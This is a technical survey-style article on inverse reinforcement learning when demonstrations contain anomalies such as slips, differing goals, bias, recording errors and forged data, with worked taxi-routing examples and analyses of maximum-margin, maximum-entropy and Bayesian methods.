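# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations that contain anomalies

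## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and the ways demonstrations go wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what people were trying to achieve from what they did. It takes demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions a demonstrator took in them, and looks for a reward function that explains them. A reward function gives each situation and action a number, and it explains the demonstrations if the recorded behaviour makes sense as an attempt to accumulate as much reward as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function by hand and a program searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formally defined the inverse problem and gave three algorithms for it.

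Learning a reward, rather than copying the demonstrator, lets a robot handle situations the demonstrations don't cover. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. If it copies an expert's turns, it gets stuck at the first intersection the expert never visited, but it can plan a route anywhere if it has learned that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs.

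Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is good at the task. But recordings of real behaviour often contain wrong turns, beginners' attempts, private errands and errors from faulty sensors. Here, an anomaly is a demonstration, or part of one, that did not come from near-optimal pursuit of the reward to be learned. Whether a reward learned from such recordings can be trusted depends on how many anomalies they contain and what kind.

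### A taxi driver's choices as a formal problem

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Every formal term in their model of the city has an everyday meaning. A state is the road segment the taxi is on, and there are more than 300,000 states. An action is a choice of where to go at an intersection, and there are more than 900,000 actions. A trajectory is one trip written out as states and actions in order, so "trajectory" and "demonstration" mean the same thing. A policy is the driver's rule for choosing an action in each state. The passenger's destination is an end state, where negative reward stops accumulating. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the taxi got there, the model is a Markov decision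 process.

Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The reward, which is a negative cost, is a weighted sum of these counts, and learning it means finding the weights. They also assumed that the weights stay the same whatever the destination, so they could learn a single reward function from trips all over the city.

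Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. Each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 90% of its value. For a trip that ends, one can also add up the rewards without discounting, as in the Pittsburgh model.

The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose a driver at a junction can reach the station in 12 minutes by the bridge or 15 by the tunnel, and the reward is −1 per minute. Then Q is −12 for the bridge and −15 for the tunnel. The action gap, which is the difference in action value between the best action and another one, is 3. A driver who takes the tunnel loses three minutes even if every later turn is optimal.

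Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as finding the reward that best explains a set of trajectories, given the states, the actions and how actions lead from one state to the next. Their definition also requires the learner to observe every trajectory perfectly, a condition that taxi data constantly violate.

### Many rewards fit the same driving

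Demonstrations alone don't determine which reward best explains them, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. The most extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every route optimal, including the one the driver took. Doubling all rewards also leaves the best route unchanged.

Less obviously, one can give the driver a token for every mile closer to the station and take one back for every mile further away. All routes to the station from the same starting point then earn the same net number of tokens, so their ranking doesn't change, even though the reward on each road looks quite different. Researchers call this potential shaping.

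Several sensible-looking rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example of a small environment where the demonstrator keeps returning to one state, which then leads at random back to itself or to one of two others. A high reward at any of the three states would explain this behaviour. Similarly, a taxi driver who keeps returning to the rank outside the station may like the rank itself or one of the places its passengers often ask for.

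Better recordings do not remove this ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that the reward is not identifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. The ambiguity is therefore a separate problem from anomalies, and would remain if every driver were flawless. They also show that observing someone pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, narrows down the reward much further. For example, a year of trips before a bridge closes and a year after would help identify a driver's reward more than two years of trips before the closure.

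### Strict optimality and the Boltzmann model

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a behavioural model, which states how the two are linked. The simplest is strict optimality, in which the demonstrator only takes actions with the highest action value. Under this model, if the reward counts only minutes, the driver at the junction above always takes the bridge. A trip through the tunnel then has probability zero, so observing even one rules out the minutes-only reward.

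The usual alternative is the Boltzmann model, which makes worse actions rarer but never impossible:

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s, and Q is computed for the candidate reward R. The rationality parameter β (Ramachandran and Amir write α) sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. With the three-minute gap and β = 1, the driver takes the tunnel about 5% of the time. This rises to 18% at β = 0.5 and drops to roughly one trip in 8,000 at β = 3. At β = 0 the driver picks either route with equal probability, and as β grows without limit the model approaches strict optimality.

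β has no meaning apart from the scale of the reward. If the reward counts seconds instead of minutes, every Q grows sixty-fold, and β has to shrink by the same factor to predict the same driving. So "β = 1" describes a careful driver in one paper and a hopeless one in another.

The two models also leave different amounts of ambiguity about the reward, which Skalse and Abate (2024) characterise exactly in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the demonstrator really is Boltzmann with a known β, the behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that move reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering its expected value. That is enough to recover the correct ranking of all policies in that environment. Perfectly optimal behaviour shows which policies are best but, outside trivially small problems, does not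 determine how the others rank. Boltzmann behaviour reveals more because the frequency of each mistake shows how much reward it loses. Neither result carries over to a changed environment. For example, if the city reverses a one-way street, a reward learned beforehand may recommend the wrong routes, even though it fitted the old network perfectly.

Ziebart and colleagues preferred a close relative of the Boltzmann model that applies the same exponential to whole routes rather than to single turns. If three routes are equally good and two of them begin with the same turn, a driver choosing turn by turn splits evenly at the first junction, so the third route gets half the trips and the other two get a quarter each. A driver choosing among whole routes takes each a third of the time. The difference matters for fitting road data, though in both versions worse behaviour is exponentially rarer.

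*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) collects the justifications for the exponential form. One is that it is the least committal distribution consistent with certain facts about the observed behaviour. Another is that it describes an agent that must spend energy to find out which option is best. The paper also notes that marketing researchers often use a different model, in which people maximise a utility with random noise added. None of these is a law of psychology, and Skalse and Abate stress that human data differ observably from data simulated under the standard models. Some misspecification, meaning a mismatch between the assumed link from reward to behaviour and the real one, is therefore always present.

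A behavioural model combines with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions before anyone has looked at the demonstrations D. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the distribution afterwards:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

Suppose one candidate reward counts minutes, and under a second the driver dislikes the bridge so much that the tunnel scores 3 higher. If both are equally likely initially and β = 1, a single trip over the bridge moves the odds to about 20 to 1 in favour of the first. Real problems have far too many candidate rewards to list, so programs draw samples from the posterior instead.

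### Contamination

Suppose now that a share 1 − ε of the data comes from the assumed demonstrator, and the remaining share ε comes from something else. Then ε is the contamination rate, and the probability of seeing a trajectory τ is

P(τ) = (1 − ε) · P(τ | R) + ε · G(τ)

where G stands for whatever produces the anomalies, be it a lost driver or a broken GPS unit. The definition puts no restriction on G.

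The contamination rate ε needs a unit, which is easy to overlook. If a trip involves 100 decisions and the driver has an independent 1% chance of slipping on each, about 99% of decisions are clean, but about 63% of trips contain at least one slip. A method that accepts or rejects whole trips therefore faces a much higher contamination rate than one that works decision by decision.

ε depends on the behavioural model as well as on the recordings. A three-minute detour is an anomaly if drivers are assumed to be strictly optimal, but ordinary under a Boltzmann model with β = 0.5. The detour may not even be an error. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) treats drivers as always optimal and attributes the apparent randomness in their routes to rewards that an outside observer cannot fully see. For example, a driver who avoids a flooded street looks erratic to a learner without weather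 data.

For one of the best-known results in the field, Ziebart and colleagues cut their traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% of them as too short, too cyclic or too noisy before any learning began. That figure is not an estimate of ε, because the filter removes trips of fewer than ten road segments even if they were driven perfectly, and it would keep a smooth twenty-minute ride to the wrong address.

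### Seven kinds of imperfection

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) attributes imperfect demonstrations to limited skill, resource constraints or data corruption. A finer division is useful because different imperfections violate different assumptions.

Occasional slips are the mildest anomalies. A driver who knows the way might miss an exit and loop back. This breaks strict optimality, and the Boltzmann model was designed to allow for such errors. But it treats slips that cause long delays as far rarer than those that cause short ones, whereas an exit that adds fifteen minutes may be just as easy to miss as one that adds two. With β = 1 and reward measured in minutes, the model predicts that a driver choosing between the right road and one fifteen minutes longer will choose wrongly about three times in ten million.

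Sometimes a whole trajectory is anomalous, as when a driver new to a district spends an hour wandering to learn its streets. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly exclude this case by assuming that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward and is not exploring. They also assume that the policy stays fixed over time, which lets them treat each decision as independent evidence and multiply the probabilities. Independence also fails on the driver's trip, because the bad turns all have the same cause.

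A driver may also be pursuing a different goal, and doing it well. For example, someone driving home after a shift might make an efficient detour to a child's school. Every turn is close to optimal for a different reward, which violates the assumption that one reward function lies behind all the data. Even people making the same journey often differ in purpose. In Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, 21 students chose among seven routes between two familiar places, and no route got more than eight votes in any of six situations, such as rush hour or fresh snow. The same paper cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 recorded routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner, but that does not make the other 65% errors.

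Lower skill differs from an occasional slip because it affects everything a person does. The Pittsburgh drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience on the job, with a median of nine years. A beginner who wants the same thing as a veteran but does not know the back streets loses a little time on trip after trip. This violates both strict optimality and the assumption that a single β describes everyone in the dataset.

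Systematic bias pushes errors in one direction. For example, a short-sighted driver always takes the road that is clear for the next two blocks, even when it ends in a jam. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human Irrationality*, model such a person as someone who plans only a few steps ahead. They model over-optimism and loss aversion in a similar way, by altering one term in the calculation of long-run value. Systematic bias violates the assumption that departures from the best action are random noise around the true action values. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) observes that a fixed β carries this assumption. More recordings of the same driver do not average the bias away.

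Demonstrations can also contain recording errors or data from another agent, even when the driver did nothing wrong. The Pittsburgh devices logged a noisy position every 6 to 10 seconds, and software had to work out which road the taxi was on. It also had to guess where one trip ended and the next began, which was hard because a quick stop to let a passenger out looks much like a long red light. In a few cases, two drivers who shared a taxi also shared a logger, so one person's file could contain another's driving. All of these problems violate Arora and Doshi's condition that the learner observes trajectories perfectly.

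The last kind of anomaly is deliberate corruption. For example, a garage owner who wants more traffic might submit invented trips that all pass the garage. Errors from a faulty GPS unit don't depend on the learning method, but a forger can choose trips for their effect on the learned weights and make each one look unremarkable. This breaks the assumption that anomalies arise without regard to the learning method, which makes a small ε much less reassuring.

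## What anomalies do to the inferred reward when they are ignored

A program that doesn't account for anomalies treats a lost driver's trip as evidence of what drivers want. The harm depends on how the program infers a reward from behaviour. Some methods rule out the true reward after a single bad action, while others shift their estimate a little with every bad trip.

### Strict optimality

Under strict optimality, each demonstration leaves a set of feasible rewards, those that make the demonstrated behaviour optimal, and the program keeps only the rewards that belong to every set. Kim and colleagues show that this intersection can only shrink as demonstrations arrive. More data therefore can't restore the true reward once a demonstration has excluded it. For example, after a single tunnel trip rules out the minutes-only reward, no number of later trips over the bridge can bring it back.

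The program also gives no warning of the error, because the all-zero reward is consistent with every dataset and so the intersection is never empty. After 999 trips over the bridge and one through the tunnel, the only rewards left are those under which the two routes tie, which implies that drivers have no preference between them.

### Maximum-margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, allow some violations at a price. They want each demonstrated path to score higher than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the difference between the two paths. One simple measure of difference is the number of states that the alternative visits and the demonstrator did not. If f(τ) is the list of feature counts for a path τ, such as its miles on each type of road, and w is the list of reward weights, the condition on demonstration τᵢ is

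w·f(τᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w·f(τ) + L(τ, τᵢ) for every alternative τ

Here L is the required margin, and the slack ζᵢ is the amount by which the demonstration falls short of it. The program jointly minimises the size of the weights and a penalty on either the slack or its square.

This method favours rewards that make every demonstrated path the best one, even if the path is bad. Suppose the bridge takes 12 minutes and the tunnel 15. Let c be the inferred cost of a minute, and let the required margin be 1. A bridge trip has slack 1 − 3c until c reaches 1/3, and none after that. A tunnel trip has slack 1 + 3c, which grows with c. Bridge trips therefore stop affecting the inferred cost once c reaches 1/3, but a tunnel trip keeps pushing it down however large c is.

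The inferred c then depends heavily on the choice of penalty. If the program penalises the slack itself and the preference for small weights is negligible, c stays at 1/3 until tunnel trips make up half the data. If it penalises the squared slack, c falls to (1 − 2ε)/3, a 20% reduction at 10% contamination. The squared penalty, which Ratliff and colleagues used in their experiments, gives the worst violations the most influence.

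Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, used an extension of maximum-margin planning to learn terrain costs for Crusher, an off-road robot vehicle. They note that some demonstrations are unachievable, because no permitted cost function makes them optimal. For example, an expert may turn left around a large obstacle when turning right would have been slightly shorter. If the ground is the same on both sides, only a cost of zero would make the longer path as good as the shorter one. The program therefore keeps lowering the cost of that terrain everywhere it occurs.

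In one example from Silver and colleagues, an expert took an unnecessarily long path across grass. This lowered the cost of grass so much that the planner could no longer reproduce a second, reasonable demonstration. When they gave equal total weight to the terrain whose cost should rise and the terrain whose cost should fall, the cost of grass came out about 12% higher and the planner reproduced the second path.

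Much smaller errors did more damage in another example, where two demonstrated paths ran slightly too close to some trees. Silver and colleagues let the program replace each path with the best one inside a narrow corridor around it, and the average cost of trees tripled. A person watching the original drives might not have noticed anything wrong. Each example comes from a single map, so the figures illustrate the mechanism, not typical effect sizes.

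### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart and colleagues objected that maximum-margin planning has trouble when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative, which often happens with imperfect demonstrators. Their method, maximum entropy IRL, only requires the learned model to match the demonstrations on average. Many distributions over trips would do that. Their method picks the one with the highest entropy, which expresses no preference among trips beyond what the match requires. It gives a trip τ the probability

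P(τ | w) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(τ)) over all possible trips. The rationality parameter does not appear because the weights absorb it.

The program chooses w to make the recorded trips as probable as possible. Write f̄ for the average feature counts of the recorded trips. The average log-probability of a recorded trip is then

ℓ(w) = w·f̄ − log Z(w)

The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ P(τ | w) f(τ), which is the average feature count that the model itself predicts. Calling this E_w[f], the gradient is

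∇ℓ(w) = f̄ − E_w[f]

If the recorded trips contain more motorway miles on average than the model predicts, the program raises the weight on motorway miles. It stops adjusting the weights when the recorded and predicted averages agree for every feature.

Now suppose that a share ε of the trips is anomalous. Let μ₀ be the average feature counts of the normal trips and μ_G those of the anomalous ones. With enough data, the average that the model has to match is

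f̄ = (1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ_G = μ₀ + ε(μ_G − μ₀)

Contamination therefore shifts the target by ε times the difference between the anomalous and the normal average. If normal trips contain two hard left turns on average, anomalous trips contain seven, and ε is 10%, the model has to produce an average of 2.5. The program does this by giving hard left turns a smaller penalty than drivers actually do.

Collecting more trips doesn't remove this bias. If the number of hard left turns has a standard deviation of 2.5 across all recorded trips, the random error in its average is about 0.25 after 100 trips and 0.025 after 10,000. The bias is 0.5 in both cases. In the larger dataset it is twenty times the random error, so the program estimates the weight precisely but incorrectly.

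The bias is zero if the anomalies have the same average features as the normal trips, which can happen when some lost drivers turn left too often and others too rarely. But the bias has no upper limit. If one trip in a thousand circles a block 250 times, its thousand left turns raise the average number of left turns per trip by about one.

When the feature averages match, the learned policy earns exactly as much as the demonstrators did on average, under any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Ziebart and colleagues present this as a guarantee of good performance because it holds even if the learned weights are wrong. But if the demonstrations contain anomalies, the policy performs only as well as the average demonstration, anomalies included. If 10% of trips are anomalous and each wastes ten minutes, a policy that reproduces the learned distribution wastes an average of one minute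 per trip.

How far the weights move depends on how consistent the demonstrators are. For small ε, the change in w is approximately

Δw ≈ Σ⁻¹ · ε(μ_G − μ₀)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature counts across the trips that the uncontaminated model would generate. If normal drivers almost never make a U-turn, the number of U-turns hardly varies from trip to trip, and even a small rise in the average requires a large change in the weight.

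Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting error can be large even when the data as a whole look good. For a version of maximum entropy IRL with a separate rationality parameter for each demonstrator, they construct datasets in which some mixture of the demonstrators is arbitrarily close to optimal. But under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy scores below the maximum by at least a fixed amount. They attribute this to likelihood fitting, which tends to give high reward to whatever people do often, whether or not it is a good idea. This is a worst-case result, and it does not show how often such datasets occur in practice.

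Errors that cluster in certain places also distort the inferred reward. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the standard model produces similar levels of randomness in every state, whereas taxi drivers are probably more rational in some parts of a city than in others. Suppose drivers generally behave as if β = 1, but at one confusing interchange they behave as if β = 0.25. If the wrong exit adds four minutes to the trip, they take it 27% of the time. A program that assumes β = 1 everywhere will infer that the wrong exit adds only one minute.

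### A choice between two actions

The simplest case is a single choice between a better and a worse action, with a true action gap Δ. Under the Boltzmann model, the demonstrator picks the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)). At β = 1 and Δ = 2, p is 88.1%.

Suppose that 10% of the data always show the worse action. The better action's share drops to 0.9 × 88.1% = 79.3%. A program that knows β and ignores the contamination looks for the gap that would produce this share, and finds

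ln(0.793 / 0.207) = 1.34

The inferred gap is a third too small, but its sign is still right. For the program to prefer the worse action, the better one's share must fall below one half, which happens when ε exceeds

(1 − exp(−βΔ)) / 2

For β = 1 and Δ = 2, this threshold is about 43%. For Δ = 0.2 it is about 9%, because the demonstrator already picks the worse action 45% of the time and a few more bad choices raise that share to half.

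| β | True gap | Share of better action, clean data | Inferred gap at 10% contamination | Contamination that reverses the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 55.0% | −0.02 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 1.34 | 43% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.995% | 2.20 | just under 50% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 73.1% | 0.13 | 32% |
| 5 | 2 | 99.995% | 0.44 | just under 50% |

When anomalies are ignored, a more reliable demonstrator can lead to a larger error in the inferred reward. At a true gap of 2, raising β from 1 to 5 cuts the inferred gap from 1.34 to 0.44. A demonstrator with β = 5 would choose the worse action about once in 22,000 decisions, but that action appears in one in ten of the observed decisions. The program can fit this rate only by inferring a much smaller gap in reward between the two actions.

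By contrast, the ranking inferred from the more reliable demonstrator stays correct even at almost 50% contamination. When the true gap is only 0.2, greater reliability keeps the ranking correct at 10% contamination and leaves the inferred gap closer to the truth.

These thresholds apply when all the anomalies favour the worse action. If the anomalous 10% are random choices instead, the better action's share at β = 1 and Δ = 2 is 84.3% and the inferred gap is 1.68. Random choices cannot reverse the ranking of two actions, because they only bring the shares closer to one half, but they can hide a small gap when there are few demonstrations.

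### Errors of size and errors of ranking

A policy depends on how the reward ranks the available courses of action, so an error in the size of the rewards can be harmless. *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2018) reports such a case in a chasing game. Worse demonstrations led to a recovered reward with a smaller range, but the resulting policies performed about equally well. According to the paper, this is because rescaling a reward hardly affects which states the players prefer.

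However, contamination can shrink large reward gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. In the table, a gap of 2 at β = 1 shrinks to 1.34, while a gap of 10 shrinks to 2.20. If 10% of the data always show the worse action, the inferred gap at β = 1 cannot exceed ln 9 ≈ 2.20, however large the true gap is. Serious mistakes therefore look only slightly worse than minor ones.

This can lead to a bad decision even if every choice in the data is still ranked correctly. Suppose a level crossing adds ten minutes to a trip and a narrow street adds two, and the program has learned both delays from separate choices with 10% contamination. It then has to plan a trip over either one level crossing or four narrow streets. The true delays are ten minutes for the crossing and eight for the streets, so the streets are better. The inferred delays are 2.20 and 5.36, so the program picks the crossing.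 The size of a reward matters when a planner has to add several rewards together, or weigh a small certain loss against a small chance of a large one.

Direct reversals often lose little reward, because preferences between options with similar rewards reverse first. At β = 1 and 10% contamination, only reward gaps below about 0.22 can change sign. If reward is measured in minutes, each such reversal wastes at most about 13 seconds, but a trip with 30 such choices could lose more than six minutes.

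Arora and Doshi argue for the same reason against judging a learned reward by how close its numbers are to the true ones. Rescaling a reward changes its numbers but not the optimal policy, and two rewards that differ at only a few important states can lead to very different behaviour. Counting the states where the learned policy picks the wrong action isn't reliable either, because one wrong action at a crucial point may ruin the whole task. They recommend the inverse learning error, which is the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one, both evaluated under the true reward. Researchers can compute it only when they know the true reward, which usually means in simulations.

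### Experiments with different kinds of noise

*Investigating the Extent to which Inverse Reinforcement Learning can Learn Rewards* (Perdikis, 2023), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, shows how differently the two kinds of error can behave. It tests maximum entropy IRL in a five-by-five grid, where the agent has to travel from one corner to the opposite one. Each dataset contains 200 simulated trajectories, and Perdikis repeated each test 100 times. He measured how far the learned reward deviated from the reward that the same algorithm learned from clean demonstrations, and checked whether an agent following the learned reward reached the goal.

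Perdikis corrupted the demonstrations in three ways:

- With random-action noise, the demonstrator takes a random action at each step with probability p.
- With bias noise, each action's probability in the demonstrator's policy has a chance p of being reset to one quarter. The distorted policy then generates all 200 trajectories.
- With sparse noise, a share q of the trajectories is anomalous. In those, the demonstrator takes a wrong action at each step with probability one half.

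| Noise | Highest level tested | Reward deviation at that level | Failures to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random action | 80% of steps | about 120% | 2 in 100 runs at p = 0.7, 17 in 100 at p = 0.8 |
| Bias | 40% of action probabilities | about 35% | some at p = 0.05, more from p = 0.15 |
| Sparse | 80% of trajectories | just over 60% | none |

Bias noise changed the reward least but damaged behaviour most, so ranking the three kinds of noise by reward deviation alone would give the wrong order of harm. Random actions are spread evenly over the four directions, so they obscure the demonstrator's preference without replacing it with another. Bias noise distorts every trajectory in the same way, and the program cannot distinguish these distortions from real preferences. The learned rewards also varied widely between repeats because each repeat drew a new set of distortions.

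With sparse noise, the agent reached the goal even when 80% of the trajectories were anomalous, but the demonstrators in those trajectories still followed the optimal policy at about half of their steps, and their errors went in various directions. A dataset in which 80% of drivers were heading efficiently to a different destination would be a much harder test. The deviation in the reward grew roughly linearly with the share of anomalous trajectories, as the shift of ε(μ_G − μ₀) would suggest.

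Perdikis warns that the demonstrations were artificial and the grid very small. The noise levels are also hard to compare, because p refers to steps in one test and to policy entries in another. The contrast between scattered and repeated errors is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

Noise in demonstrations can reduce the learner's performance much more than the demonstrator's. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) added random noise to the controls of simulated machines while a skilled program demonstrated each task. In Hopper, a task in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward, the highest noise level lowered the demonstrator's average return by about 10%, from 3,222 to 2,888. The comparison method f-IRL, which tries to match how often the demonstrator visits each state, fell from 96% of the demonstrator's return to 43%.

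Other tasks were less sensitive. In Walker2d, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, f-IRL fell from 99% to 78% of the demonstrator's return, and on a simple pendulum it fell only from 107% to 93%. The learners also had to act with noisy controls, so part of each drop may come from a harder learning problem rather than a distorted reward.

Xu and colleagues also tested their own method, which assumes that the machine executed a slightly different control from the one the demonstrator intended. On Hopper it stayed between 95% and 98% at all three noise levels. The method models the noise as a normal distribution around the intended control, which is the same form of noise the experimenters added. Xu and colleagues concede that human errors may follow other patterns, for example because people plan badly or lack information.

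## Why Bayesian inference tolerates some anomalies, and how many

Ramachandran and Amir offered Bayesian IRL partly as a way to learn from demonstrators who make mistakes. Their method gives every candidate reward a probability instead of looking for the one that explains the behaviour, so a mistake lowers the probability of the true reward without ruling it out. Much of this tolerance comes from the Boltzmann model, which non-Bayesian methods can use too. Most of the tolerance that Bayesian inference adds disappears as data accumulate. If one decision in ten is anomalous, this can happen after about fifty decisions.

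### The likelihood and the prior

Because Ramachandran and Amir treat decisions as independent evidence, the likelihood of a set of demonstrations is a product over the recorded decisions:

P(D | R) = ∏ᵢ [ exp(βQ(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σₐ exp(βQ(sᵢ, a)) ]

Ramachandran and Amir describe β as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. β is specific to each demonstrator, so a user could give a veteran driver a higher value than a beginner. For simplicity, they treat β as a fixed parameter, so the user has to supply its value.

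Ramachandran and Amir write the denominator in this formula as a constant and leave it out of their sampling, but it changes with the reward function, because a function that gives high rewards everywhere makes every action score well. *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) shows how ignoring the denominator can lead to the wrong conclusion. In its example, a person teaches a robot to hold a cup and demonstrates the horizontal position. Under the paper's chosen reward function, this demonstration scores −5 if the person wants the cup horizontal, although it is the best possible demonstration of that goal, and −1.57 if the person wants it vertical, although it is then the worst possible one. A robot that compares only these scores concludes that the person wants the cup vertical.

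Hoegerman and Losey also simulated 100 people teaching each of three robot tasks, and ignoring the denominator gave the least accurate rewards every time. Later Bayesian work generally includes the denominator. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) use the formula above, as do the calculations below.

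Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior over some range when nothing is known about the reward. If most states probably don't matter, they prefer a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero. For tasks with a few goal states, they use a prior with peaks at both ends of the range. They also built a prior for adventure games in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, and it gave better results than the uninformed priors.

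*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that a uniform prior over rewards makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others, even before any demonstrations are seen. A user who chooses this prior to express ignorance about the reward therefore still assumes something about the behaviour.

### PolicyWalk

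To sample from the posterior, Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk among the candidate rewards and visits each region about as often as its posterior probability warrants. It works on a grid of possible reward vectors:

1. Pick a random reward vector R on the grid and compute its optimal policy π.
2. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid at random, and call it R̃.
3. Compute the action values of π under R̃. This is cheap, because with the policy fixed they are a linear function of the rewards.
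4. If some action now scores higher than the one π chooses, π is no longer optimal. Update it, which usually takes only a few steps because the new optimal policy is similar.
5. Divide the posterior probability of R̃ by that of R. If the ratio is at least 1, move to R̃. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
6. Go back to step 2. After many rounds, average the sampled reward vectors to estimate the posterior mean.

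The method tolerates bad demonstrations because, in step 5, the walk still visits rewards under which a recorded turn is a poor choice, though less often.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the sampler needs grows only with the square of the number of states N. The proof assumes that rewards are no larger than about 1/N, which they justify by noting that rescaling a reward doesn't change the optimal policy. But at a fixed β, smaller rewards also shrink the action gaps, so each decision carries less evidence. Under this assumption, the whole dataset can change the relative probability of two rewards by only a bounded factor, however large the problem. The guarantee therefore covers cases where the demonstrations barely change the posterior. In practice, according to *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, the most important factor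 for this method was where the sampler started.

The cost is another problem. Bajgar and colleagues point out that standard Bayesian IRL may have to solve the full planning problem thousands of times. Their own algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes action values and works backwards to the reward:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

This takes much less computation than going from rewards to action values. But the method samples from the same kind of posterior as PolicyWalk, so it is no more tolerant of anomalies.

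Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian IRL on two kinds of imperfect demonstrator in random environments with 10 to 1,000 states. One was a program that learned by trial and error and stopped somewhat short of the optimal policy. The other planned slightly fewer steps ahead than the task required. In both cases, Bayesian IRL recovered better rewards and better policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But both demonstrators were competent and pursued the reward to be learned. The experiment is therefore evidence that Bayesian IRL tolerates slightly suboptimal demonstrations, but it doesn't test contamination by demonstrators who are lost or pursuing a different goal. It also can't separate the effect of the likelihood from the effects of the prior and the averaging.

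### The finite penalty for bad actions

Under the Boltzmann model, an action whose value is Δ below that of the best action is exp(βΔ) times less likely to be chosen. Strict optimality makes this factor infinite, so Bayesian inference that assumed it would be no more tolerant of anomalies than non-Bayesian methods.

Maximum entropy IRL has a finite penalty without being Bayesian. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun write its likelihood one decision at a time, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q), where Q accounts for random choices later in the trip. Choi and Kim prove that maximum entropy IRL is equivalent to picking the most probable reward under a uniform prior, so the finite penalty comes from the behavioural model.

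A finite penalty can still be large. In a choice between two actions, observing the worse one pushes the inferred gap Δ down exp(βΔ) times as hard as observing the better one pushes it up. At β = 1, offsetting one bad decision takes about seven good ones if the gap is 2, and about 22,000 if it is 10.

### The prior

A prior helps most when there are very few demonstrations. Suppose the true gap is 2, β is 1, and the prior is a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. If the only recorded decision is a mistake, the most probable gap drops from 2 to 1.23, so the program still ranks the better action higher. Maximum likelihood, which uses no prior, would estimate that the worse action is infinitely better.

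But this prior carries only about as much weight as six observations. If 10% of the data always show the worse action, the flat-prior estimate is 1.34, as in the previous section's example. The prior raises this to about 1.50 with 20 observations, but with 2,000 the estimate is back at 1.34, even though the prior was centred on the correct answer.

A prior has a lasting influence only if it rules something out altogether. For example, if it gives zero probability to every reward under which drivers enjoy delays, no number of lost drivers can lead the program to infer such a reward. This keeps the inferred penalty for a minute of delay from having the wrong sign, but lost drivers can still distort its size. The same prior also prevents the program from ever learning that a driver really does prefer the slow road.

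### Several rewards in play

The posterior shows how many rewards fit the demonstrations almost equally well, which a method that returns a single reward does not. A planner can use this information. For instance, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the posterior to choose a policy either by its expected return or by a risk-averse criterion.

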